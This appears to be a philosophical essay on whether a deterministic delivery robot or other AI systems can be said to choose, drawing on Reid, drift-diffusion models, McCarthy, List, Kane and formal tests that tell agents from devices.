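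Reid and Clarke would reject the second premise. Suppose a woman on her way to work sees the injured stranger, feels drawn both to stop and to walk on, and uses her active power to stop. If we say she stopped because the injury mattered more to her than being late, we seem to be explaining her choice by strength again. If nothing explains it, her stopping looks like an accident. Reid would say that *she* explains it, and that anyone who insists on a further cause is already treating her as a balance. This position is coherent, but it makes the power very hard to detect.

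Behaviour won't reveal whether the robot has what Reid called active power. The robot can override a strong habit when its judgement goes the other way, which is roughly what Reid admired in people who resist temptation. But this would not have convinced him that it has active power. He imagined puppets with understanding and will but no active power, and wrote that one might call them "intelligent machines", though they would still be machines. A sceptic who follows Reid has to show that people have this power and that programs lack it. People have a strong natural conviction that they have it, but that is rather weak evidence about how their brains work.

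Hobbes, Leibniz and Edwards would reject the first premise, and that reply seems more promising. If the woman's concern for the stranger had no tendency to make her stop, it would be odd to call her more of a chooser for that reason. Someone might still say that choosing requires the ability to do otherwise, but that is a different condition and would need a separate argument.

Rejecting the first premise doesn't show that the robot chooses, since a pair of scales also responds to the heavier side. The parity argument removes only the objection that the robot just selects the strongest attraction. A sceptic can still raise others that may be good, for example that nothing matters to the robot or that it doesn't understand what a promise is.

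### Accumulating evidence

The second premise is also partly an empirical claim, and psychologists have better tools for testing it than Reid had. Their best-known model of simple decisions, the drift-diffusion model, represents a decision between two options as a running total of noisy evidence that starts at 0 and changes until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other.

Suppose the total has to reach +5 for a person to help the stranger and −5 for them to keep their promise. The considerations favour helping, so each moment adds 1 on average. This average is the drift. Each moment also adds some random noise, because attention wanders and brain cells are unreliable. Here are two runs with the same drift:

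| Moment | Noise in run A | Total in run A | Noise in run B | Total in run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 2 | −3 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | +2 | 4 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | −1 | 4 | −3 | −5 (keeps the promise) |
| 5 | +1 | 6 (helps) | | |

In run B the weaker side wins. If time is continuous, the drift is *v*, the noise has standard deviation *s*, and the thresholds are at +*a* and −*a*, the probability that the favoured side wins is

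1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*/*s*²)).

With *v* = 1, *s* = 2 and *a* = 5, this probability is about 92%. A closer conflict that halves the drift lowers it to about 78%. Doubling the thresholds raises it to over 99%, but the decision then takes more than twice as long on average. So the model explains why people are slower and less consistent when the considerations are nearly balanced.

If people work roughly like this, the strongest motive does not *always* prevail. This doesn't help Reid much, because the exceptions come from noise, and a random fluctuation is not a power that the person exercises. It would be strange if people could choose only because noise determined the outcome in 8% of cases. A defender of parity can replace "the strongest attraction wins" with "stronger attractions are more likely to win".

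The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, seem to be important for turning such competitions into movements. On a widely held account, they continuously inhibit the brain's movement centres. When signals from the cortex favour one action strongly enough, the striatum, which receives most of the basal ganglia's input, lifts the inhibition on that action while the others stay inhibited. When signals conflict, another part can increase the inhibition on all actions, which gives the competition more time to resolve.

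This is a selection rule of a sort, but it would be a mistake to treat the basal ganglia as the place where people make up their minds. Parkinson's disease disrupts these circuits, and people who have it can struggle to start a movement they have already decided to make.

### Moral conflict with money at stake

Most experiments of this kind use simple perceptual judgements, such as which way some dots are moving. Gautheron, Quinton and Smeding (2024), in *Conflict in moral and nonmoral decision making*, used a task closer to the robot's problem. They showed 42 undergraduates short descriptions of actions, some moral ("vandalize a park") and some not ("write an email"), each with a gain or loss of €1 or €100. The students moved a mouse along a scale from "Not at all" to "Absolutely" to say whether they would do each action, while the computer recorded the cursor's path.

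A conflict arose when the money opposed the action's appeal, for example when a student would lose €100 by doing something they would otherwise like to do. Gautheron and colleagues flipped the scale where necessary, so that 1 was fully on the side a student generally favoured for that action and −1 was fully on the other side. Answers averaged 0.68 without conflict and 0.23 with it. Moral and non-moral actions hardly differed without conflict, but with it, answers about moral actions were 0.48 closer to the favoured side than answers about non-moral actions. When €100 was at stake, conflict moved the average for non-moral actions to the other side (−0.26), while the average for moral actions remained on the favoured side (0.38).

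Conflict also slowed the students' decisions, from an average of 2.34 seconds to 2.55. Moral decisions were not significantly faster overall, but the cursor left the centre earlier, after about 35% of the movement compared with 55% for non-moral decisions. When €100 favoured the opposite choice in a non-moral decision, the cursor tended to start towards one side and then turn back.

Gautheron and colleagues then built a model that resembles evidence accumulation but allows answers anywhere on a scale. It consists of a row of units, each standing for a position on the scale. The action and the money each feed activity into the row at a position that reflects their appeal. Units excite their neighbours and inhibit the rest, so that one patch of activity eventually suppresses its rivals and draws a simulated cursor towards it. They tried two explanations of why moral considerations hold up better:

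- In the *amplitude* version, moral considerations produce a stronger input, by a factor of 2.5.
- In the *delay* version, moral considerations are no stronger, but non-moral ones arrive 75 milliseconds later. The early arrival can suppress its rival before the rival gets going.

Both versions reproduced the main pattern of answers. The amplitude version fitted them more closely at first (an error of 0.16 against 0.28), but manual tuning nearly removed the difference. The delay version matched the cursor paths better, because only in that version did the cursor leave the centre later for non-moral decisions. Gautheron and colleagues therefore lean towards it, though they think both mechanisms may be at work. Both versions also predicted that moral decisions would be clearly faster, but the students' moral decisions were not.

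The factor of 2.5 illustrates Reid's worry. The researchers chose it by adjusting the model until it matched the final answers, so it measures the moral motive's strength by that motive's success. The delay version gets similar answers from a head start, which is closer to Hobbes's idea that timing matters. The rest of the model is less open to Reid's objection, because the appeal of each action came from other people's ratings of words and the researchers did not use the cursor paths to fit the model.

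The study offers suggestive evidence for the second premise. The students' answers shifted with the size of the opposing attraction, even for moral actions, and a fairly simple competition model reproduced much of this pattern. But the students were only saying what they would do, the money was imaginary, and they could compromise, whereas the robot must either stop or not. The researchers also inferred what counted as a conflict from the students' answers, and had to exclude 35% of the cursor paths because the students had been wiggling the mouse to gain time. Reid could accept all of the results, since he expected motives to influence people.

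### Brains and language models

Even if people and programs both select by strength, they might do it so differently that the parity argument compares unlike things. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares recordings from animals' brains with five language models. The author declares that AI models helped write and run the analysis code and draft the text. The preprint examines how much of a system's next state comes from new input and how much from its own current state. The author calls the second part "autonomous", which here does not refer to self-government.

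The method fits an equation of the form

next state = *A* × current state + *B* × input + noise

where *A* captures how the system carries on by itself and *B* captures how input changes it. In one part of rats' brains, input alone explained about 10% of the variation in the next state, and the current state explained a further 73%. In the language models, input explained 48–56% and the current state a further 26–33%. This contrast is fragile. When the author described the input to two of the models with two numbers instead of eight, both came out as mainly autonomous. With eight numbers on each side, the difference between those models and the rats' brains remained.

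The other main finding of the preprint *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* is that, in rats, the brain's own activity became slightly more persistent after the animal committed to a choice. The preprint reanalyses recordings by Luo and colleagues (2025), which include activity from the striatum, of rats that listened to clicks on their left and right and judged which side had more. Luo and colleagues had estimated when each rat committed itself, after which further clicks no longer affected its choice. The measure of persistence rose after that moment from about 0.90 to 0.93, where a value closer to 1 means that a disturbance fades more slowly. It rose in 75 of 115 sessions. This confirms a change that Luo and colleagues had already reported, but the evidence that the change is tied to commitment, and not just to the start of the clicks, is weaker.

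The language models showed no such rise as they generated text, but the test was too noisy to detect one as small as the rats'. The comparison is also uneven because a rat has to hold on to its choice until it moves, whereas the models were completing factual statements and had nothing left to do once they had produced the answer. Neither task involved a moral conflict, and the models' task didn't involve deciding what to do.

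In a more informative control experiment from the same preprint, the author trained small neural networks on a version of the clicks task. Some were recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, and others were feedforward networks, which pass information in one direction. All of them reached about the same accuracy, but persistence at commitment generally rose more in the recurrent networks. The difference was clear when the networks had to wait before answering but inconsistent when they didn't. So systems can perform equally well using different internal processes, and someone who rejects the parity argument might hope to find choosing in one of those processes.

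But the recurrent networks are programs too. If persistence after commitment were what turned selection into choice, a small network that counts clicks would have a better claim to choose than the delivery robot or a chatbot that can discuss the stranger's injuries at length.

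## Whether a program has alternatives to choose between

Even someone who agrees that people follow their strongest motives may feel that the delivery robot lacks something people have, namely a second thing it could have done. Once its totals are (3, 5), it stops for the stranger, and it would stop every time if an engineer kept restoring it to that exact state. A sceptic can turn this into an argument:

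1. An agent chooses only if more than one action is possible for it.
2. Only one action is possible for a deterministic program in a given state.
3. So a deterministic program never chooses.

The conclusion follows only if "possible" means the same thing in both premises. In premise 2, an action is possible if it is consistent with the program's code, its input and its complete internal state. Driving on is impossible for the robot in this strict sense. Premise 1 sounds obvious, probably because we read "possible" more loosely there. A woman reading a menu regards the soup and the fish as possible because the kitchen has both and the waiter will bring whichever she asks for. She doesn't consider whether the exact state of her brain is consistent with ordering soup. If a neuroscientist later proved that it wasn't, she could arguably still say she chose the fish.

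Incompatibilists accept premise 1 in the strict sense. In that sense it also applies to people, so the sceptic can't use it against programs alone unless human brains are indeterministic in some way that matters. Anyone who rejects the argument has to explain what the looser sense is.

One old proposal is that an agent can do whatever it would do if it chose to. The robot meets this condition, since it would have driven on if K had had the higher total. But the proposal also implies that a woman who is terrified of spiders can pick one up, because she would if she chose to, when she may be unable to choose to. Another proposal is that an action is possible, for the purposes of choice, if the agent represents it as open. This fits the definition of a choice as a decision between options that the agent represents as open to it, and some ordinary cases support it. For example, someone in a locked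 room who believes the door is unlocked can decide to stay, although she could not have left.

### Agents that compare what would happen

The second proposal has a precise version in McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence as a field, splits the mechanism behind an action into two parts. One part works out the available actions and their consequences. The other determines which consequences the agent prefers and carries out that action. He writes Result(*a*, *s*) for the situation that follows if the agent does *a* in situation *s*. With two actions available, the agent then does

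Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if it prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and *a*₂ otherwise.

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who prefers any situation in which he is richer. One action would leave John with $2 million and the other with $1 million. The theory of results gives the outcome of each action without implying that either will happen, so in this part of the theory John has two possibilities. Once the Choose formula is added, the theory implies that he takes the $2 million. A deterministic agent can therefore use a theory with several possible futures to work out what to do. This is how McCarthy reconciles the two meanings of "possible". The results are simplified situations that the agent calculates with, not complete states of the world, so the options exist in the agent's model whatever physics allows.

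Many systems fail McCarthy's test. A frog that flicks out its tongue when it sees a fly probably doesn't compare catching the fly with leaving it. A blink reflex protects the eye without any choice, but a person weighing whether to walk through bushes that might scratch their eye is making one. People often practise a skill to replace comparison with a faster, automatic response.

McCarthy thinks ordinary chess programs have free will in his sense, because they compare the consequences of different moves. The usual program for noughts and crosses does too. But noughts and crosses has so few positions that a programmer could list the right move for each in a table. A program that only looked up its moves in the table would play identically but would not have free will in this sense. So whether an agent has it depends on the agent's internal structure, which its behaviour may not reveal.

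Behaviour can still provide evidence. McCarthy suggests letting an ape push a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. Six baffles then deflect the prize to either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, which gives 64 combinations. If the ape learned from 32 of them and then got the other 32 right without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it was predicting where the prize would go.

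The computer scientist Gary Drescher draws almost the same distinction. A *situation-action machine* has rules that lead directly from a situation to an action, while a *choice machine* works out what would happen if it took each of several actions and selects one on that basis. A choice machine can be fully deterministic, and in *Good and Real* (2006) Drescher argues that free choice arises from deterministic mechanisms. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he describes choice as a kind of computation. He thinks it is as silly to deny that a choice is taking place because its outcome was already certain as it is to deny that someone is adding a list of numbers because the total was already certain.

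Drescher's comparison is a good answer to the claim that determinism makes deliberation an illusion. The robot can't find out that helping has the better result without working out what would happen if it drove on, so considering the option it rejects is a real part of the process. A fatalistic robot that skipped this step would do worse. But the comparison doesn't settle the sceptic's main complaint, because she can agree that the computation takes place and still deny that it amounts to choosing. McCarthy is untroubled by this objection and offers the term "imitation free will" to readers who object on philosophical grounds to calling it real.

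Whether the delivery robot chooses between alternatives again depends on where its (0, 4) came from. If the sight of someone on the ground triggers it directly, the robot is a situation-action machine. But the robot might instead predict that the stranger would otherwise wait an hour for help and that stopping would make the parcel ten minutes late, then score the difference at 4. It would then be comparing consequences, as Winfield's robot does when it simulates its moves. Even so, the 3 for habit would still come directly from the situation. If habit rose to 6 near the deadline, the robot would drive on even though its comparison of consequences favoured helping, so it would have gone through most of a choice and then acted on habit instead.

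McCarthy also considers a more general version of his theory, in which the agent prefers one *action* to another, whatever the results. The delivery robot passes this version in any case, since having the higher total could count as being preferred. But then a program with a table of moves could presumably pass too, by "preferring" whichever move the table listed. McCarthy doubts this version because he doesn't see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except through their results, and his caution seems right.

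### Alternatives at the level of the agent

The philosopher Christian List wants more than options in an agent's model. He thinks that a free agent really does face a fork in the road, and that this is compatible with deterministic hardware. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions, which he takes to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient for free will:

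- *Intentional agency.* The system acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* It sometimes has different courses of action open to it.
- *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

Under the test for the third condition, an intention causes an action in the relevant sense if the agent would not have acted without the intention, and would also have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. List's intention to vote "yes" in a committee causes him to raise his arm, because he raises it whenever he has the intention and doesn't when he lacks it. The exact pattern of activity in his brain fails the test, because he would also have raised his arm if the pattern had been slightly different. The robot's judged worth does quite well, since the robot would keep its promise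 without it, but helps when it is present, even if habit rises from 3 to 4. The test doesn't settle whether a pair of numbers is a belief or an intention.

List judges all three conditions by asking how best to explain the system. In the version he first posted, in late 2024, he asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to see the system as an agent with choices and control. In the final version, of August 2025, he asks only for "good explanatory reasons" to see it that way, which looks easier to meet. He can still hold that free will is real and doesn't just depend on how an observer sees the system. He thinks a good explanation in terms of agency can be evidence that agency exists, just as a good explanation in terms of gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

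Explanations in terms of goals presuppose alternative possibilities. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter had several parties to choose between, evaluated them somehow and chose one on that basis. List thinks we make the same assumptions about an AI system whenever we explain its behaviour as a decision, for example when we ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping.

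The fork is compatible with determinism because a description of an agent leaves out most of the physical detail. Suppose that the delivery robot estimates how badly the stranger is hurt from a camera image, and that tiny differences in the image can alter the estimate. Three exact physical states, p1, p2 and p3, might all count as "has a promise to keep and sees an injured stranger":

```
Agent level:      has a promise to keep and  --+-->  helps
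                  sees an injured stranger     |
                  (p1, p2 or p3)               +-->  keeps the promise

Physical level:   p1  -->  q1   (helps)
                  p2  -->  q2   (helps)
                  p3  -->  q3   (keeps the promise)
```

The physical level is deterministic because each physical state leads to exactly one next state, but the agent level is not, because the same agent-level state can lead to two different actions. List says that something is possible at a given level if it is consistent with the system's state *as described at that level*, and he thinks the agent's level is the relevant one for free will. On this view, Premise 2 of the sceptic's argument can be false of the robot even though it is true of the robot's circuits.

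One objection is that the robot was in p3 all along and that the second possibility reflects our ignorance. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List replies by comparing free will with unemployment. Quantum mechanics has no concept of unemployment, but nobody should conclude that everyone has a job. He argues that free will is also real, and that physics is the wrong place to look for it. The comparison helps to show that a property can be real without appearing in physics, but it is less convincing about possibility. A full physical description doesn't contradict the claim that someone is unemployed, whereas it does seem to contradict the claim that the robot in p3 might help.

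The delivery robot also raises a problem about what belongs in the agent-level description. If the description includes only the promise and the injured stranger, the robot has two possible actions. But there is at least as much reason to include the totals, since they represent how strongly the robot's considerations favour each option. Once the description includes (3, 5) and the rule that the higher total wins, the robot has only one possible action, even though the description doesn't mention circuits. For the robot to have alternatives in List's sense, its agent-level description has to leave out what explains why it helped.

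List probably wouldn't count this robot as free anyway, since he doesn't attribute free will to a chess computer or a thermostat. We can explain a chess computer by its goals, or by a rule that takes each position on the board to the next. List thinks the second explanation is just as good and by some standards simpler, so we shouldn't attribute free will to the computer. He says the same about a thermostat. The robot only adds three pairs of numbers, which is simpler still. List and McCarthy disagree outright here, since McCarthy's standard example of a free machine is a chess program.

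On the chess case, List concedes in a footnote that the supposedly simpler explanation may not have eliminated choice if its rule for the next position has to refer to the computer's goals. Formal tests of agency try to make this comparison between explanations exact. List also suggests that an AI system could qualify as making choices if it were too complex to explain in practice without referring to goals. That makes the verdict depend uncomfortably on the people doing the explaining, since a research team could overturn it by coming to understand the system's workings, without changing the system.

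### Voyager and an imaginary drone

In 2025 the Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela applied List's three conditions to systems built around large language models. According to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, his two examples are Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, an assassin drone he made up. He is interested in agents that combine a language model with units for memory, planning and execution. Such an agent can set its own goals, break them down into plans and revise its tactics based on the results.

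Martela argues that the only viable way to explain what Voyager and Spitenik do is to assume that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He concludes that both have functional free will. He doesn't claim that they are conscious, or that they have what he calls physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes.

The case for Voyager is much stronger than the case for the delivery robot. If Voyager digs for iron because it plans to make a pickaxe, a list of calculations inside the language model would not usefully explain the digging. But "only viable" is a strong claim, because there are also explanations between the levels of calculations and intentions. An engineer could say that the planning unit wrote "get iron" into memory and the execution unit retrieved it. Martela might reply that this already describes a goal, in which case the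 disagreement is about whether such an entry is an intention or only functions as one.

Spitenik adds little evidence, since its inventor also determined what it does. Even if a drone's behaviour has to be explained by its goals, that doesn't show that the drone has weighed anything morally. Martela himself says, in an Aalto University press release reprinted by Neuroscience News, that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, and that AI has no moral compass unless someone programs one into it.

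### Loss of control, and responsibility

List's fork may be a disadvantage to the agent. Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, argues that indeterminism in a choice, to the extent that it has any effect, makes the agent less responsive to its reasons. Suppose you correctly see that you have good reasons to choose A over B. If those reasons don't determine your choice, you might choose B and be worse off. If the chance of choosing B were one in a million, the harm would be negligible, but so would the effect of the indeterminism. Adding that you, the agent, cause the undetermined action yourself doesn't help, because you would still have ended up with B, and other people might now hold you responsible for it.

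Kokko's objection concerns the agent level, where List locates alternatives. If an agent-level description includes everything psychologically relevant and still allows two actions, then nothing the agent believes or wants explains why it took one rather than the other. If the description leaves something out, Kokko thinks the apparent alternatives may only reflect our ignorance. He suggests that, on List's account, choices could be random with respect to the agent's reasons while the agent still has no real option to do otherwise.

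List developed a reply with the Swedish philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. They distinguish the actions an agent can take from those it can take *with endorsement*. A person may be able both to tell the truth and to lie, but endorse only telling the truth. She tells the truth freely, because she could have lied and she endorses what she does. If she lied, she would not be acting freely. List also points out that having several options doesn't make them equally likely. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict this, but he still regards it as his choice.

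Kokko doesn't think endorsement solves the problem if the whole process remains indeterministic, because the agent might still do the thing it doesn't endorse. That wouldn't count against the claim that its endorsed actions are free, but it would be odd to value an ability whose only use is to act against one's own judgement. He proposes instead that the agent's reasons determine the choice, and that the indeterminism lies elsewhere at the psychological level. For the delivery robot, this could mean that both actions are open given what the robot represents before it weighs them, but that the weighing has only one possible result. This would preserve a kind of openness for List while leaving the robot in control. But this openness is close to what McCarthy describes, and it won't satisfy a sceptic who wanted more than one action to be possible at the moment of choice.

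*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* argues that List confuses functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without human intervention, with the kind of free will that supports responsibility. In the paper's view, that kind of free will requires an agent to revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values, and therefore requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. The paper also raises the concern that developers will blame their products by saying that the system decided.

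This is partly unfair to List. He says explicitly that moral responsibility requires moral cognition as well as free will, and that animals may have free will without moral cognition. The critics also say that he rejects emergence, although he describes free will as an emergent phenomenon. Their worry about developers is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on whether the system decides. A company can be responsible for sending out a badly trained employee even if the employee made the decision that caused the harm.

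Their point about goals is better. An engineer gave the delivery robot its reasons to be punctual, and it can't question whether punctuality is worth caring about. List would answer that control over everything that shaped one's goals is too much to require. Judges don't require it of defendants, and no human being has it. That seems right about where goals come from, but it doesn't address the ability to revise them, which many people have to some degree and the robot doesn't. Still, someone who never questions her ultimate goals makes decisions every day, so this ability may matter more for responsibility than for deciding.

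### Adding a random number

If determinism were the robot's only defect, an engineer could easily fix it by making the robot draw a random number and take the option with the lower total 30% of the time. The number would have to come from an unpredictable physical process, such as radioactive decay, because most software calculates its "random" numbers from a fixed formula and a starting value. Two actions would then be possible for the robot even in the strict sense of premise 2, and the sceptic's argument would no longer apply.

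Hardly anyone would say that the robot has now started to choose. A thought experiment by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen helps explain why. In it, a woman called Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, and nothing determines which she will do. God rewinds the universe a thousand times to the moment just before she acts. In some replays she lies and in others she tells the truth, although everything about her up to that moment is the same, so her choice begins to look like a matter of chance. Van Inwagen dismissed arguments of this type in 1983, but as McCall and Lowe recount, he later concluded that this "Replay argument" is valid.

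If the modified robot faced the same situation a thousand times, it would drive past the stranger about 300 times, even though it would weigh the promise and the injury the same way each time. The random number makes the robot less reliable at acting on its judgement and brings no benefit. Similarly, picking at random between acceptable patches does not make Lasquety-Reyes's forager more of a chooser than Winfield's robot, which compares predicted outcomes.

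Libertarians, who believe that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out, mostly agree that randomness isn't enough for free will. The American philosopher Robert Kane, one of the best-known libertarians, thought that people are ultimately responsible for what they do only if they are also responsible for whatever made them do it, including their character. To avoid an endless chain of earlier causes, he held that some actions, which he called self-forming actions, must be undetermined and must help to form the character that later actions come from.

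Kane's main example closely resembles the delivery robot's problem. A businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to the meeting for the sake of her career. In Kane's account, she is trying to do both, and the conflict between the two efforts causes indeterminism in her brain. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Chance plays a part in the outcome, but that doesn't make the outcome an accident, just as it is no accident when a marksman with a slightly unsteady hand hits the target.

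Drawing a random number after the robot has added up its totals doesn't fit Kane's account, because the robot isn't trying to do the thing it happens to get, and the result has no effect on what it will care about later. An engineer could imitate more of the account by building two processes that each work to get their own option carried out, letting noise from their competition affect which one wins, and having the winner strengthen its own weight for the future. Van Inwagen's replays would apply to this robot as they do to the businesswoman. If Kane's defence works for her, the sceptic can't use determinism to explain why it fails for the robot. The sceptic would have to argue that the robot's processes aren't really trying to do anything, or that its reasons aren't its own.

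## Tests that tell an agent from a device

Some philosophers and computer scientists propose tests to separate agents, which pursue goals, from devices, which only react. The tests replace the question of whether a robot's processes are really trying to do anything, which seems impossible to settle by experiment, with one that an experiment might answer.

Most of these tests descend from the intentional stance, one of Dennett's three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), uses a thermostat to explain the other two. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics to work out when its circuit will close. From the design stance, we assume that it will regulate the temperature because its makers built it to. From the intentional stance, we would treat it as a rational agent that wants the room at 20°C, believes it is at 17°C, and therefore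 turns on the heating. Dennett thinks that a system has beliefs if this last method predicts its behaviour well. In a 1981 passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), he calls such a system "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

One objection is that thermostats would then have beliefs. Dennett accepts that we can just about take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, but it adds very little, because the design stance predicts the same behaviour as easily. The intentional stance adds much more with people. If we know a woman has promised to be at work by nine, we can predict that she will walk faster, take a taxi or phone ahead. A complete physical description of her body might predict each movement but would not show what those actions have in common. Dennett calls such regularities "real patterns".

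Wong has two worries about judging agency by behaviour alone. First, people attribute agency far too readily, even to geometric shapes moving on a screen, as the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed in 1944. Second, if we discovered that a system had no internal mechanism that could plausibly support agency, we would stop attributing agency to it, however well it behaved. The second point seems right. If the delivery robot turned out to be under someone's remote control, we would stop calling it the agent, although its movements would be the same.

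*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) grants that the intentional stance is often useful for language models, but notes that their apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that they readily respond to a description of a situation as if it were an instruction to play a role. So attributing a belief to a model may predict its behaviour in one conversation but not in the next.

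### Comparing two descriptions

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. It describes a device by a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall", and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less efficiently. An observer then calculates how probable the system's behaviour would be under each kind of description. Christian List makes the same comparison informally when he asks which explanation of a system is better.

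Let *M*_g be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have, and let *M*_d be its probability if the system is a device, averaged over possible mappings. If the observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could respond only to its previous move and whatever was in front of it, which makes 24 situations, each with its own response.

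In one case the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The natural logarithm of the path's probability was −11.31 under the agent description and −18.16 under the device description. The agent description therefore made the path about 940 times as probable (*e* to the power 6.85), and the probability that the triangle was an agent was about 99.9%. The single goal "reach the magenta balloon" explains nearly every step, whereas a device description needs separate responses for the different situations along the way. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description was far more probable. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent.

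The result depends on which descriptions the observer considers. In another case, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The test classed it as an agent if the observer allowed for occasional changes of goal, but favoured the device description if agents had to stick to one goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative.

A more serious problem is that the experimenter could steer the triangle. The triangle had no goals or mechanism of its own, yet the test gave it a 99.9% probability of being an agent, presumably because the test had detected the goals of the person moving it. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the triangle decided where to go.

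The delivery robot is a poor subject for this test because it selects between only two actions. "Stop if the camera detects someone on the ground" and "get injured people help" are about equally simple descriptions, so the robot is a borderline case, like a thermostat. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make the general complaint that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, each is already so simple to describe that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description.

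### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues also object that Orseau's test considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. Kenton and colleagues propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for acting, if its actions affected the world differently.

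They explain this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse goes left or right, but there is ice, so it sometimes slips the other way. There is cheese at one end. Their causal graph has an arrow from the mouse's direction to its position, and another from its position to its reward. They then give each of these variables a *mechanism variable*, which describes how the variable depends on its causes:

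| Variable | Its mechanism variable |
|---|---|
| Direction | The mouse's rule for picking a direction |
| Position | How slippery the ice is (the mouse goes the way it intended 75% of the time) |
| Reward | Where the cheese tends to be (on the right 90% of the time) |

If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3. If the experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had a chance to learn of the change will start heading left. The mouse's rule responded to the location of the cheese, so the graph gets an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the direction's mechanism. To find all such arrows, the experimenter changes one variable at a time while holding the others fixed.

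An arrow like this isn't yet enough to identify a decision. Kenton and colleagues add two checks:

1. Cut the direction off from its effects, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whichever way it heads. If its rule stops responding to where the cheese is, the rule had been responding for the sake of what the direction would bring about.
2. Cut the reward off from anything it affects in turn. If the rule still responds to where the cheese is, the mouse cares about the reward for its own sake.

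The arrow from the reward's mechanism passes both checks, so the direction counts as a decision node and the reward as a utility node, meaning something the decision aims at. The mouse also responds to how slippery the ice is, but the arrow representing that response fails the second check, because the mouse would ignore the ice if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. The mouse's position is therefore only a means of getting the cheese.

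Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals under certain demanding assumptions. For example, agents must always do what is best for their goals, and the experimenter must be able to set every mechanism at will. If the assumptions don't hold, the procedure can identify decisions that aren't there.

### The delivery robot, tested twice

Suppose the delivery robot helps by calling an ambulance, which it can do only if it stops. In the first version, an engineer has fixed all three forces in advance, so the forces are (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 4) whenever the robot sees an injured person. In the second version, judged worth favours helping by 4 because the robot predicts that the injured person will wait an hour for help if it drives on and a few minutes if it stops.

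Now suppose the robot's phone has broken, so the stranger will wait an hour whatever the robot does. Both versions receive a signal that it is broken. The second version now predicts no benefit from stopping, so its judged worth falls to (0, 0).

| | Stopping gets the stranger help | Stopping is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed forces | (3, 5): helps | (3, 5): stops anyway |
| Judged worth from predicted outcomes | (3, 5): helps | (3, 1): keeps the promise |

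Only the second version changes its action, and it also passes the two checks. Its rule responds to whether a call would shorten the stranger's wait. If a passer-by were going to call an ambulance anyway, the robot's action would not affect whether a call was made, and its rule would no longer respond to this. So the choice between stopping and driving on is a decision node, and the decision aims to shorten the stranger's wait. The call is only a means, because the robot would no longer stop to make one if calls didn't bring ambulances sooner.

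Psychologists use a similar test, called outcome devaluation, to separate goal-directed actions from habits. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) explains that the experimenter trains an action with a reward and then makes the reward worthless. A goal-directed action then stops, while a habitual one continues. By this standard, the first robot's helping is a habit, even though one of its forces is called "judged worth".

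A single trial can mislead, though. If sympathy were 4 instead of 1, the second robot's total would be (3, 4) with the phone broken, and it would stop for the stranger as the first version does. It would still predict outcomes, but its predictions wouldn't affect what it did. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can detect a goal only if the goal changes the system's behaviour in some situation the experimenter can create.

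### Whether adaptation during training counts

An engineer who knew the phone would be broken might have given the first robot a judged worth of (0, 0) from the start. So the robot adapts only together with its engineer.

Kenton and colleagues make the same point about thermostats. If someone changed a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would behave as before, so it isn't an agent by their definition. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a trained reinforcement learning program generally keeps the same policy when its actions start to have different effects, whereas retraining would give it a different one. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but not usually the trained program.

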